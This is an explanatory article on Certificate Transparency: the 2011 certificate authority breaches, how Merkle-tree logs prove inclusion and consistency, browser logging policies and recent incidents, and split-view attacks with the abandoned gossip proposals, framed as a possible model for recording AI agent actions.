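# Certificate Transparency and other public transparency logs as models for records of AI agent actions

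## The certificate authority break-ins of 2011 and the public log built in response

A transparency log is a public list that only grows, and anyone who monitors it can catch its operator altering or removing an entry. The web has used such logs since 2013 to expose wrongly issued certificates, the electronic documents that tell a browser whether it has reached the right website. Software publishers and messaging services have since adopted the design, and some engineers now propose using it to record the actions and promises of AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or company. The design grew out of two break-ins in 2011 at companies that browsers relied on to vouch for websites, and its features are easiest to understand as responses to what went wrong there.

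### Certificates and the companies that issue them

A browser that opens an https address needs a cryptographic key belonging to that site, so that nobody along the way can read or change the traffic. A certificate ties a domain name to such a key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by having them publish a random value in the domain's DNS records. According to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*, an explanatory page from the project that promotes these logs, browsers have a built-in set of root certificates from CAs the browser makers have accepted. The CAs use the roots to certify intermediate certificates, and the intermediates to sign the certificates of ordinary sites. The browser accepts a site's certificate if the chain of signatures leads back to one of its built-in roots.

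This check does not tie a domain to a particular CA. Browsers accept several hundred CAs, the Google engineer Ben Laurie wrote in *Certificate Transparency* (*acmqueue*, 2014). Any of them can vouch for any domain, so a bank that buys its certificate from the most careful CA is no safer from a careless one. An attacker who gets the careless CA to sign a certificate for the bank's name, and can steer a victim's traffic, can pose as the bank without the browser raising a warning. In 2011 the bank also had no dependable way to find out. Laurie's colleague Adam Langley wrote in *Certificate Transparency* (2012), talk notes on his blog ImperialViolet, "Certificates are public statements that everyone trusts, but they aren't public record".

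### Comodo and DigiNotar

On 15 March 2011 an intruder broke into a user account at a partner firm that handled certificate orders for the CA Comodo, and ordered nine certificates. They were for login or mail pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, and for Mozilla's browser add-ons site. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo issued them between six and eight in the evening, and an internal check caught them almost immediately. The company revoked all nine. In its *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), Comodo said it could confirm only that the attacker had received one, for Yahoo's login page. It also said its servers already listed that certificate as revoked when somebody first tested it, on a site in Iran. Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, on evidence it described as circumstantial.

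Comodo warned the browser makers and the affected domain owners straight away. Others found out about a week later. On 22 March, Jacob Appelbaum used a public mailing list to announce a blog post on detecting CA compromises, and the next day Hodges (2011, *comodo incident report*) sent the same list a link to Comodo's account.

DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for government services, fared far worse. In *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) traced the intruder from DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 to the network segment with the CA servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first rogue certificate, which covered Google's subdomains, on 10 July. DigiNotar's automated test for comparing issued certificates with its back-office records was out of order. When staff restored it on 19 July, they found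 a mismatch. They revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, according to Fox-IT's interim report, Prins's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (2011). At the end of July, the company believed it had contained the incident.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a certificate warning in Chrome. Chrome raised the warning because Google had built an extra check into the browser for its own sites' certificates, a protection few other sites had. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, after German and Dutch government response teams had passed the news along.

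By then the interception had run for more than three weeks. Investigators could measure it because browsers check with the issuing CA's server whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server had kept records of these requests. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 distinct internet addresses that had sent requests about the rogue Google certificate, 95 per cent of them in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mostly of proxies, private networks and exit points of the anonymity network Tor. The figure is a rough guide to the number of people, since many users can share an address, one user can appear under several, and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not make the check. The interceptor could have read mail and collected login cookies, which, as Prins pointed out, would also have given access to the victims' other Google services.

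Neither DigiNotar nor Fox-IT could determine how many certificates the intruder had made, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues called the total unverifiable. The log files showed 531. Investigators had 333 of these certificates, 332 from DigiNotar's databases and one from the Iranian user's post. The other 198 were known only from log lines that gave a name but no serial number. CAs revoke certificates by serial number, so DigiNotar had no ordinary way to revoke these. Fox-IT also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate or log line. Many probably belonged to rogue certificates, though software errors or abandoned requests could have produced some of them. The serial number of the certificate used against Gmail users survived only in a deleted database file that investigators recovered.

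The records were unreliable because they were stored on the machines whose activity they recorded. The intruder had administrator rights on the CA servers, and somebody had deleted or altered database records there. The CA software signed its log files, and nearly all of them passed verification. A valid signature shows that nobody has edited a file, but it doesn't show that the software logged every certificate. The logging service had been off for about eight hours on one server on 2 July and for six and a half hours on another on 11 July. Fox-IT concluded that a log with no signs of intrusion was no evidence that the server was uncompromised.

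As a remedy, DigiNotar changed its server on 1 September to return "revoked" when a browser asked about any certificate not on a list of known ones. The server had previously returned "good" even for serial numbers it had never recorded. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Laurie recalled that the eventual loss of DigiNotar's root certificates stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market.

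### From the break-ins to a public log

*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 22 November 2011) proposed a way to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. It did not try to prevent CAs from issuing certificates without the owner's consent. Every public certificate would go into a public log, and servers would present proof of logging along with the certificate. Browsers would reject certificates that lacked the proof, and domain owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested.

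Laurie and Langley considered what a dishonest or compromised CA could then do. If it kept a bad certificate out of the logs, browsers would refuse it. If it logged the certificate, browsers would accept it, but the domain's owner could see it and have it revoked. The CA's remaining option was to collude with a log operator, who would supply a false proof. Laurie and Langley conceded that this would fool some users for a time. But the proof would not match the public log, and once somebody noticed, it would be evidence against the operator, and browsers would stop trusting that operator.

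One alternative had just worked, when a check built into Chrome exposed the DigiNotar certificate. Laurie argued that such "pinning", in which a site fixes in advance which certificates browsers should accept for it, does not extend to the whole web, because a site that loses its key becomes unreachable until the pin expires, and a list kept inside Chrome makes Google one more party that everyone must trust. He also rejected "notaries", services that scan the internet and report whether they have seen a certificate before, because an unfamiliar certificate may only mean that the site has renewed. Langley's announcement of the plan, ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), added a practical constraint. Browsers cannot depend on reaching any server except the one the user asked for, since firewalls and hotel login pages can block the connection, so the proof has to arrive with the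 certificate. He also explained that certificates should be published because only the site itself can say which of its certificates are valid.

Emilia Käsper, also at Google, joined Laurie and Langley in writing a draft specification, *Certificate Transparency* (2012), and the version that the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published in June 2013 as RFC 6962. RFC 6962 states that the logs do not themselves prevent wrongful issuance but let the parties named in certificates detect it (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). It does not specify what those parties should do next, but Laurie, Langley and Käsper expected them to use existing channels for dealing with bad certificates. The published protocol also lets a log hand out a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, because CAs would not delay issuance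 to wait for a finished proof.

If browsers had required public logging in July 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the Google certificate before Chrome, or any other browser that checked, would accept it. Every usable rogue certificate would have been recorded in full, including its serial number, on machines the intruder did not control. Logging would not have kept the intruder out of DigiNotar's network, and it would have shortened the interception only if somebody at Google had been reading the log.

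### How a log proves what it contains

Certificate Transparency relies on a Merkle tree, a data structure that makes tampering easy to detect. It would be simpler for everybody to download the whole log regularly and compare copies, but that would waste bandwidth and storage. The tree is built from a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 32 bytes. Changing the input changes the output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

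Take a log with eight entries. The operator hashes each entry to get eight leaf hashes, A to H. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root:

```
                 ABCDEFGH
               /          \
           ABCD            EFGH
          /    \          /    \
        AB      CD      EF      GH
       /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
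      |    |  |    |  |    |  |    |
      1    2  3    4  5    6  7    8
```

Here AB stands for the hash of A joined to B, ABCD for the hash of AB joined to CD, and so on. Changing entry 3 changes C, CD, ABCD and the root. Before hashing, the specification puts the byte 0x00 in front of each entry and 0x01 in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off an interior node of the tree as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. For example, a log of six entries has ABCD on the left and EF on the right.

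The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which Certificate Transparency calls a signed tree head. It contains the number of entries, the time and the root hash. The signature stops the operator from later denying what the log held.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree behind a checkpoint. Suppose a browser or an auditor holds entry 3 and a checkpoint for eight entries. The operator supplies three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The checker then

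1. hashes entry 3 to get C;
2. joins C to D and hashes them to get CD;
3. joins AB to CD and hashes them to get ABCD;
4. joins ABCD to EFGH, hashes them, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the checker holds it, because nobody could have found substitute hashes that lead to the same root. The checker does not need to see any other entry.

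A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries and now receives one for eight. The operator supplies the hashes EF, GH and ABCD. The auditor hashes ABCD with EF, which must give the old root. It then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH, which must give the new root. Since both calculations use the same ABCD and EF, the first six entries are identical in both trees, and entries 7 and 8 came after them. The test works only if the auditor has kept the old checkpoint. Otherwise, transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns, an operator could rebuild the whole tree around an altered record, and the auditor would have nothing to compare it with.

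The proofs stay short as the log grows because each doubling adds only one level to the tree. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, so an inclusion proof takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. An operator could still keep two trees that each pass these checks and show them to different people. Those people can detect this split view only by comparing checkpoints.

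### Who does what, and three questions for any log

Logs of this kind involve four roles. The log operator accepts entries, maintains the tree and signs checkpoints. A relying party, such as a browser, acts on a logged statement and can refuse one that comes without proof of logging. A monitor reads the entries and looks for ones that should not exist. An auditor checks the operator by asking for inclusion and consistency proofs and comparing checkpoints. One organisation may fill several roles. The specification by Laurie and colleagues, for example, has monitors check the log's behaviour as well as its contents, and allows for an auditor built into the browser. A monitor has to know what a wrong entry looks like, whereas an auditor can work without understanding the entries.

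How well a log serves its purpose then turns on what the entries are, who may add them and who reads them.

*Transparent Logging*, a design guide for Google's general-purpose log software Trillian, recommends stating in one sentence what a log's entries are, clearly enough to settle most of the format. In Certificate Transparency, the entries are publicly trusted certificates. Browsers act on these same certificates, so the log is unlikely to record one thing while the browser receives another.

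If anyone can add to a log, outsiders can be confident that nobody has filtered the entries beforehand. Openness is also dangerous, because strangers can add data that can't be quietly removed. The guide's example of a bad fit is a site where people paste arbitrary text, which invites floods of junk and illegal material. Certificate logs let anyone submit but accept only certificates whose signatures lead back to a known root. This keeps out spam and ties each entry to a CA that has to answer for it. The guide compares a log to an observatory rather than a police officer. A certificate log may well accept a malformed certificate with a genuine signature, because the log exists to expose CAs' mistakes.

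"Logs are useful only if someone is watching them", according to Laurie, who wanted to limit what goes in partly because a log can grow too large for anyone to watch. Whoever watches must also be able to recognise a wrong entry. Only a domain's owner knows for certain which certificates it asked for. The Go programming language keeps a log of fingerprints for published software modules, and there anyone can spot the error that matters, which is two different fingerprints for the same version of a module.

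The proofs don't establish whether an entry is true. A rogue certificate for Google would have a valid inclusion proof, because the proof establishes only that the certificate is in the log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says that "Lies can also be recorded in logs" and compares an unread log to security-camera footage that nobody watches until after the theft. A signed timestamp shows a browser that the domain's owner has had, or will soon have, a chance to object. Laurie and colleagues wrote that the certificate may still be bad because the owner never checked the log or the CA refused to revoke the certificate.

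## How browsers make certificate authorities log what they issue

Browser makers enforce certificate logging; RFC 6962 itself provides no way to make a CA log its certificates. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject a certificate from a publicly trusted CA unless it comes with signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from logs the browser recognises. If a CA skips the logs, its customer's certificate produces an error page, and until June 2026 the CA faced no other penalty.

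### From precertificate to browser check

The easiest place for a site to carry its SCTs is inside its certificate. But the CA's signature covers everything in the certificate, so the CA needs the SCTs before it signs, and a log cannot issue SCTs for a certificate that does not exist yet. RFC 6962 solves this with a precertificate, a signed draft of the certificate the CA intends to issue. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it to run a site. RFC 6962 treats the precertificate as a binding statement of intent, so signing a wrong one is as serious as issuing a wrong certificate.

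Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, set out the sequence in a post on his blog, agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025):

1. The CA creates a precertificate with the details of the planned certificate.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns an SCT, which contains the time and the log's signature.
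4. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the site's operator.
5. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate has SCTs from enough recognised logs. If it doesn't, the browser shows an error page and refuses to load the site.

Finally, the browser removes the SCTs from the certificate to recover the content the logs signed, and checks each signature against the log's public key. A server can also send SCTs separately during connection setup, but most server software doesn't support this, according to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. Chrome also used to accept SCTs inside a CA's signed statement that a certificate is still valid. It stopped in May 2026, when far fewer than one connection in ten million used that method, according to DeBlasio (2026), *Change to Chrome's CT policy*.

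### Why the browser accepts a promise

An SCT is only a promise to log the certificate, because CAs would not wait while a log updated its tree and signed a new checkpoint. If the browser later requested a proof from the log, the log's operator would learn which site the user was visiting. The browser can check an SCT with only a public key it already has. Firefox checks SCTs as counter-signatures on the certificate, so "we don't have to do the complicated Merkle tree stuff", Mozilla engineer Keeler wrote in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Keeler also largely agreed with a critic who found the design complicated for the fairly weak security it delivers in practice.

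The maximum merge delay is the longest a log may take to add a certificate after promising to do so. Apple accepts up to 24 hours from logs that follow RFC 6962. During that time an attacker can use a rogue certificate that nobody reading the log can see. DigiNotar's rogue Google certificate worked for more than three weeks, so a one-day limit is a great improvement, but an attacker can still collect many passwords in a day. An SCT with no matching entry counts as evidence against the log only after the delay has passed. Apple and Google both cut the limit to one minute for logs in a newer format. Pierre Barre, who has written log software, argued in the discussion of Keeler's announcement that a log can add the certificate first and sign afterwards, which leaves no promise to break. But the browser sees only the signature, so it cannot tell whether the log worked in that order.

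The gap also leaves room for the collusion that Laurie and Langley had foreseen. Hardenize, a company that checks websites' security settings, pointed out that a CA would now need the help of two log operators. A CA that ran a log itself would need only one other. Of the eight log operators named in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), DigiCert, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia are CAs, and Google has a CA too. Google's main answer is SCT auditing, which it introduced in March 2021, according to *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). Some copies of Chrome report SCTs they have seen, and Google checks that the logs published the certificates.

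The log's signature also helps date a certificate. A CA can write any date in its own certificate, but it can't backdate an SCT from an independent log. When Google withdraws trust from a CA, it therefore uses the date of each certificate's earliest SCT to decide whether the certificate falls before the cut-off. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* describes the most recent case, in which eMudhra lost Google's trust.

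### What each browser requires

Google introduced the requirement in stages. From 2015 it covered only Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the applicant's legal identity (DigiCert, 2026). It now covers every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Chrome began refusing any of these that had not been logged on 24 July 2018, with version 68, according to the US government's guidance for federal agencies, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. Apple's rule applies to certificates issued from 15 October 2018 (DigiCert, 2018). Firefox followed with version 135 for desktop in February 2025 and then, according to Mozilla's developer documentation, version 145 for Android.

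Chrome requires SCTs from two logs if the certificate lasts 180 days or less, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the SCTs must come from different operators. Apple requires the same numbers for certificates issued from 21 April 2021, as Wilson (2021) announced in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*. To ensure a spread of operators, Apple counts at most one SCT per operator for the shorter certificates and two for the longer. Keeler described Firefox's requirement as essentially two SCTs. Soon no new certificate will last long enough to need three SCTs. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 and then, in March 2029, to 47, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books and newsletters.

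Android has its own Certificate Transparency policy, with the same numerical requirements as Chrome's. HTTP Toolkit's *Android 17 enables certificate transparency, and breaks custom CAs* (2026) reported that apps could opt in from Android 16 and that Android 17 turns enforcement on. The change breaks the private CAs that people install to inspect their own phone's traffic. Firefox exempts any CA that a user has added.

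An SCT counts only if the browser maker has approved the log. For Chrome, an operator applies publicly, declares that it is independent of existing operators, and then runs the log while Google tests whether it is available, keeps its promises and shows everyone the same history. Both Google and Apple want logs to be available 99 per cent of the time. Google uses six states to describe a log's life, and Apple uses the same names:

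| State | Meaning | Do its SCTs count in Chrome? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied and Google is testing the log | No |
| Qualified | Google has added the log to Chrome's list | Yes, in copies with the new list |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that enforces logging knows the log | Yes |
| ReadOnly | The log takes no new entries but still answers queries | Yes |
| Retired | Google no longer relies on the log for new SCTs | Only SCTs embedded in certificates and issued before retirement, and only alongside one from a working log |
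| Rejected | The log failed its tests, or all its certificates have expired | No |

The step from Qualified to Usable exists because some browsers are out of date. Google publishes a new list of logs every day, and a copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without a new list stops enforcing the rule. So 70 days after Google adds a log, every copy that still enforces the rule has a list that includes it, and CAs can safely use the log. The drawback is that copies with older lists accept unlogged certificates.

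### What happens to sites when a log fails

A certificate with a single SCT would stop working as soon as browsers stopped recognising the log that issued it. The site's operator usually doesn't need to do anything if the certificate has several. In May 2020 Apple retired a DigiCert log after DigiCert announced that somebody might have compromised the log's signing key. Apple continued to count SCTs that the log had issued before the retirement date, provided the certificate also had one from a working log. Under the same rule in Chrome, a certificate with two SCTs keeps working after one log is retired, and a certificate with three keeps working after two are. Wilson gave this as the reason for requiring more SCTs in longer-lived certificates, since there is more time for a log to be retired before they expire. Browsers don't make this allowance for SCTs that a server sends separately from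 the certificate, because the operator can replace those without a new certificate.

Until April 2022 Google also required one SCT to come from a Google log, a rule it had adopted when there were few operators and little experience of enforcing logging. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that the two-operator rule would replace it, so that one company's technical problems, or its decision to stop running logs, could not make all of a certificate's SCTs unusable.

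### What happens when a CA gets it wrong

CAs sometimes break these rules by mistake. Logs accept only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months, so that each log can close once all its certificates have expired. CAs therefore have to switch to new logs twice a year. In 2025, GoDaddy used the wrong logs for some certificates. An employee posting as sdeitte, in *GoDaddy* (2025), traced the problem to a bug from May 2020 that let the company's order of preference among logs override their date ranges. DigiCert had published 1 July 2026 as the end date for two of its logs but configured them to accept certificates expiring up to 7 July. The logs therefore issued SCTs for GoDaddy's certificates, and GoDaddy embedded them in 5,079 certificates. Safari checks the published dates, so it rejected those SCTs and showed visitors an error. GoDaddy learned of the fault from an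 outside researcher and had to ask its customers to replace their certificates.

Mozilla keeps the public tracker where CAs report such incidents, and it closed GoDaddy's report as "INVALID". GoDaddy had broken no rule, because no root program then required CAs to log anything.

A larger failure followed in December 2025, when CAs began issuing certificates that would expire in 2027. Google had added its own two logs for that period 40 days late, because somebody had set a timer for 70 days instead of 30. DigiCert's two were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why. CAs could have avoided the problem by downloading both companies' lists and choosing from the many other logs that both marked as Usable. Ayer searched his company's 51-terabyte copy of the logs and found 16 CAs whose certificates depended on logs that some browsers didn't recognise. He reported the problem on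 2 December. Eight days later, only five of the 16 had fixed their systems, and the rest had issued more broken certificates within the previous two days. Two of the 16, Cybertrust Japan and NAVER, had also miscopied SCTs from logs in the newer format, which made the signatures invalid.

Ayer thought the public would probably never learn the root causes. A CA that breaks a root program's policy must publish an incident report, answer questions and declare the failure at its next audit, and a CA that does this badly or often may lose the browsers' trust. None of these consequences applied here. Google's policy still treats a certificate with too few SCTs only as one that won't work in Chrome, which hurts the site whose visitors see the error.

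### The 2026 rule on precertificates

The lack of a logging requirement had been deliberate. Some customers wanted publicly trusted certificates kept out of the logs so that their domain names stayed private, and they did not need those certificates to work in browsers. Programs that did not check for SCTs would accept an unlogged certificate, and a missing log entry could not be treated as a sign of wrongdoing.

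Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA that Chrome trusts, from 15 June 2026, to submit each precertificate to at least one log in the Qualified or Usable state before it issues the certificate. It only recommends logging the final certificate as well, within 24 hours. Read literally, the requirement applies to precertificates, so a CA that issued a certificate without making one would breach only the recommendation. DigiCert told its customers that both were compulsory, which overstates the policy. It has logged everything since 1 June, removed the settings that let customers opt out, and advised those who want privacy to use certificates from a private CA.

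A CA that fails to log a certificate must now report an incident. The rule requires logging in only one recognised log and does not require enough SCTs for every browser. It would not have covered most of the failures of 2025, because most of the broken certificates had reached at least one log that Chrome recognised.

### Apps that borrowed Chrome's list

Some Android apps enforce logging with a third-party software library that downloads Chrome's list of logs each time the app starts. One person maintains the library in his spare time, and it crashes if the list is not in the expected format. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025), a talk to log operators, describes one such mismatch, which made apps from McDonald's, UPS, Deutsche Telekom, several banks and others crash as soon as users opened them. The crashes affected tens of millions of people. The library had failed in the same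 way in 2022. In January 2026, *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT* (方, 2026) reported a similar fault in apps that a company had preinstalled on its Android devices and could not update.

DeBlasio, who manages the Chrome team responsible, concluded that anyone who enforces logging should run a proper log programme or else leave enforcement to the operating system. Google has since begun to break the apps that copy its list of logs. DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* that these apps would receive a frozen version with no new logs. As existing logs close, the apps will accept fewer and fewer certificates, and Google expects all of them to fail before July 2027 unless their developers act. Google also scheduled outages of up to four hours between July and November 2026 to alert developers it could not otherwise reach.

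For apps that nobody can update, Google added two "mimic" logs to the frozen list and published their private keys. Anyone can use the keys to sign an SCT that these apps will accept. As DigiCert's *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* (2026) pointed out, any certificate can then pass the check without being logged. Google chose to keep the apps working even though they would lose the protection that the check was meant to provide.

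### Who sets the rules

Google and Apple each decide which logs count on their own platforms, and both reserve the right to drop a log at their discretion. Firefox and Microsoft Edge use Google's list. Google can also change its rules for logs quickly. A revision it announced on 3 October 2025 took effect the same day (DeBlasio, 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*).

The rules for issuing certificates, such as how a CA checks who controls a domain, come from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on ballots. No single member can grant exceptions to the Forum's Baseline Requirements, but a browser maker can add its own requirements. Apple did so in 2020, when it limited certificate lifetimes to 398 days soon after a Forum vote to shorten them had failed, as SSL.com, a CA, reported in *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days*. Google did the same in version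 1.8 of its root policy. According to DigiCert (2025), the Chrome team told a Forum meeting in autumn 2025 about the coming changes but did not put them to a ballot.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the original specification, RFC 6962, but has had less influence since. Browsers never adopted version 2.0, RFC 9162, which formally replaced it. Ayer blamed this partly on the new version's complete break with the software already in use. The newer log format, static-ct-api, changed only how monitors read the logs, not how CAs submit certificates. Its developers maintain the specification in public, but outside the IETF.

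MerkleMap, a monitoring company with its own log software, refused to support the new format. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, it complained that Google was using Chrome's market position to promote the format and bypassing the review that had made Certificate Transparency a success. The company also said that Google had banned its employees from a public mailing list during a dispute over security flaws it had reported in one of the new log programs.

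Google's defenders can point out that the IETF had already produced a standard nobody used. Google also moved to the new format gradually. It first required every certificate to have at least one SCT from an old-format log, and in November 2025 DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, asked publicly whether anyone objected to dropping that condition. Old-format logs would still count after the change. By then three operators were running approved logs in the new format, using two different programs, and many large monitors could read them. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt, writing for himself, agreed with the change. But Google could have gone ahead despite objections. CAs have little room to refuse, since few customers would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects. In February 2025 Google asked every CA in its root program to confirm that it would follow the latest policy, and according to Google's *CABF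 F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025), all of them did.

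## Split views and the unfinished plan for gossip

Browser makers can force CAs to log certificates, but they have much less control over log operators. An operator who colludes with a dishonest CA can hide a rogue certificate by omitting it from the log or presenting a split view.

In an omission attack, the operator signs an SCT for the rogue certificate but never adds the certificate to the log. The victim's browser verifies the signature and loads the page, while the domain's owner reads the whole log and finds nothing wrong. Once the maximum merge delay has passed, anyone who holds the SCT can expose the operator by asking for an inclusion proof, which the operator won't be able to supply.

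A split view gets round that check. The operator does add the rogue certificate, but to a second tree that only the victim sees. Suppose a log has two entries and everyone holds a checkpoint with the root AB. The operator then adds two more entries and builds two versions of the tree. Entry 3 is an ordinary certificate in one version and a rogue certificate, R, in the other:

```
     Shown to the victim            Shown to monitors

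           ABXD                           ABCD
          /    \                         /    \
        AB      XD                     AB      CD
       /  \    /  \                   /  \    /  \
      A    B  X    D                 A    B  C    D
      |    |  |    |                 |    |  |    |
      1    2  R    4                 1    2  3    4
```

If the victim asks for proof that R is in the log, the operator supplies D and AB. The victim hashes X with D, then AB with XD, and gets ABXD, which matches the root in the victim's checkpoint. For a consistency proof from the two-entry checkpoint, the operator supplies XD, and the victim again gets ABXD. A monitor who runs the same consistency check receives CD and gets ABCD, which matches the root in the monitor's checkpoint. The monitor can download all four entries and rebuild the tree without finding a fault. Every check passes because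 each party compares the log only with what the operator showed that party earlier.

Comparing the two checkpoints reveals the deception. The operator signed both, and both cover four entries, but their roots differ. This cannot happen in an honest log that works properly, though logs have published inconsistent checkpoints by accident. If one tree has since grown, the operator would need a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, and none exists. A victim who saves checkpoints will accept only later ones that extend ABXD, so the operator must recognise that victim on every visit and keep serving the false tree.

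In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the revised standard that browsers never adopted, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling conceded that a log could defeat auditing in this way. They concluded that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party until somebody developed a remedy, which they left outside the standard.

### Three channels for gossip

The obvious remedy for split views is gossip, in which parties compare what a log has shown them. The IETF's Certificate Transparency working group, trans, adopted a draft on it in 2015. The last version, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), described three channels for gossip.

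In the channel called SCT Feedback, a browser keeps the SCTs and certificates it receives from a site and sends them back to the same site on later visits. The site then passes them to auditors. During an attack, the browser would be sending the evidence to the attacker, so it sends the same records several times, assuming that the interception will end and the real site will receive them. The site learns little about its visitors because it already knows that they visited.

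STH Pollination uses websites as exchange points for checkpoints, which the draft calls by their older name, signed tree heads (STHs). A browser leaves the checkpoints it holds at one site, picks up others there and carries them to the next. Auditors also collect them and ask the logs for consistency proofs. A log operator could track a user by giving them a checkpoint that nobody else has and seeing where it turned up, even though checkpoints don't name websites. Browsers were therefore to ignore logs that issued more than one checkpoint an hour, and any checkpoint more than 14 days old, which leaves at most 336 checkpoints per log in circulation.

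In a Trusted Auditor Relationship, the browser sends its SCTs, certificates and checkpoints directly to an organisation the user trusts, such as an employer. The organisation therefore receives the user's browsing history. Nordberg and colleagues expected this to be the rarest arrangement, suited to web crawlers and to companies that already inspect their own networks.

The draft called for all three mechanisms because an attacker who knew which one was missing could work around the others. Sites that did not install the software for SCT Feedback would leave their visitors exposed. Pollination would protect a browser only if the browser also fetched inclusion proofs without revealing which sites it had visited, and the draft suggested routing those requests through the domain name system or the anonymity network Tor. To make the gossip harder to block, browsers were to send it over the same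 connection that loaded the page, so that blocking it would disrupt ordinary browsing. The draft also included rules for deleting records that made it harder for an attacker to flood a browser's storage with junk and push out the evidence.

### What happened to the draft

Eric Rescorla, the IETF area director who reviewed the draft in October 2017, did not think its mechanisms for making the logs publicly verifiable were viable. In *AD Review*, Rescorla (2017) called the reliance on websites "kind of a dealbreaker", since the rest of Certificate Transparency was designed on the assumption that web servers would do basically nothing, which is why CAs put SCTs inside certificates. He thought that neither Tor nor the domain name system was generally usable for fetching proofs. Browsers were supposed to request checkpoints regularly, and he asked whether any browser planned to. He also found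 a privacy leak in SCT Feedback. If a browser contacted a site from a new location only to deliver an old SCT, the site could link the two locations. The final version allowed feedback only during visits the user had intended.

Richard Barnes, whom Rescorla had asked for a second opinion, argued in a reply to Rescorla's review (Barnes 2017) that the existing standard already let an auditor check that a log was showing it one consistent history. The standard did not ensure that all auditors saw the same history, that the proofs browsers received belonged to it, or that logs added certificates on time. Auditors could check that they all saw the same history by contacting one another on a fixed schedule, without involving browsers or websites or relying on chance. This would miss an operator who lied only to a victim's browser, so Barnes also wanted browsers to be able to check their checkpoints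 with an auditor. He doubted that early warning of rogue certificates, the main incentive the draft offered websites, would motivate them, because monitors already provided it.

Few people were working on gossip. In *Gossiping in CT*, slides for the working group's November 2017 meeting, Nordberg reported knowing of no browser that had implemented the draft and of two auditing programs that used parts of it. According to the minutes (IETF, 2017), not many people had read the draft. The group also needed a document on how browsers should behave, but no browser maker volunteered to write one, and nobody from Chrome's Certificate Transparency team attended.

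Nordberg and colleagues revised their draft in January 2018, and it expired that July. The IETF lists it as "Expired (IESG: Dead)"; the IESG is the committee that approves the IETF's standards. After the committee approved version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, the working group's chairs proposed closing the group. Wouters (2021) wrote on their behalf in *Closing the WG ?* that nobody was proposing to resume any of the unfinished items. Valsorda, a maintainer of the Go language's cryptography code, said in a 2024 talk, *Modern Transparency Logs*, that gossip does not work against a compromised system. He recommended witnesses, which are independent parties that cosign a log's checkpoints.

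### Chrome's substitute

Browsers could catch omissions without gossip if they requested an inclusion proof for every SCT. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, tested browsers and read their documentation, and found no such check in Chrome, Firefox or Safari. They had no information on this point for Edge or Brave. A dishonest log operator therefore doesn't need a second tree to fool Chrome, Firefox or Safari, because those browsers don't check whether a certificate is in the first.

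Chrome's engineers left the check out to keep users' browsing history from the logs. In *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Stark and Thompson (2020) proposed that Chrome instead send Google a sample of SCTs and their certificates from users who had agreed to share extra data for security purposes. Google would check the certificates against its own records of the logs' contents and raise an alert if any were missing. In effect, Google became the trusted auditor for those users. Hardenize reported that Google saw this as a way to drop its rule that one SCT must come from a Google log.

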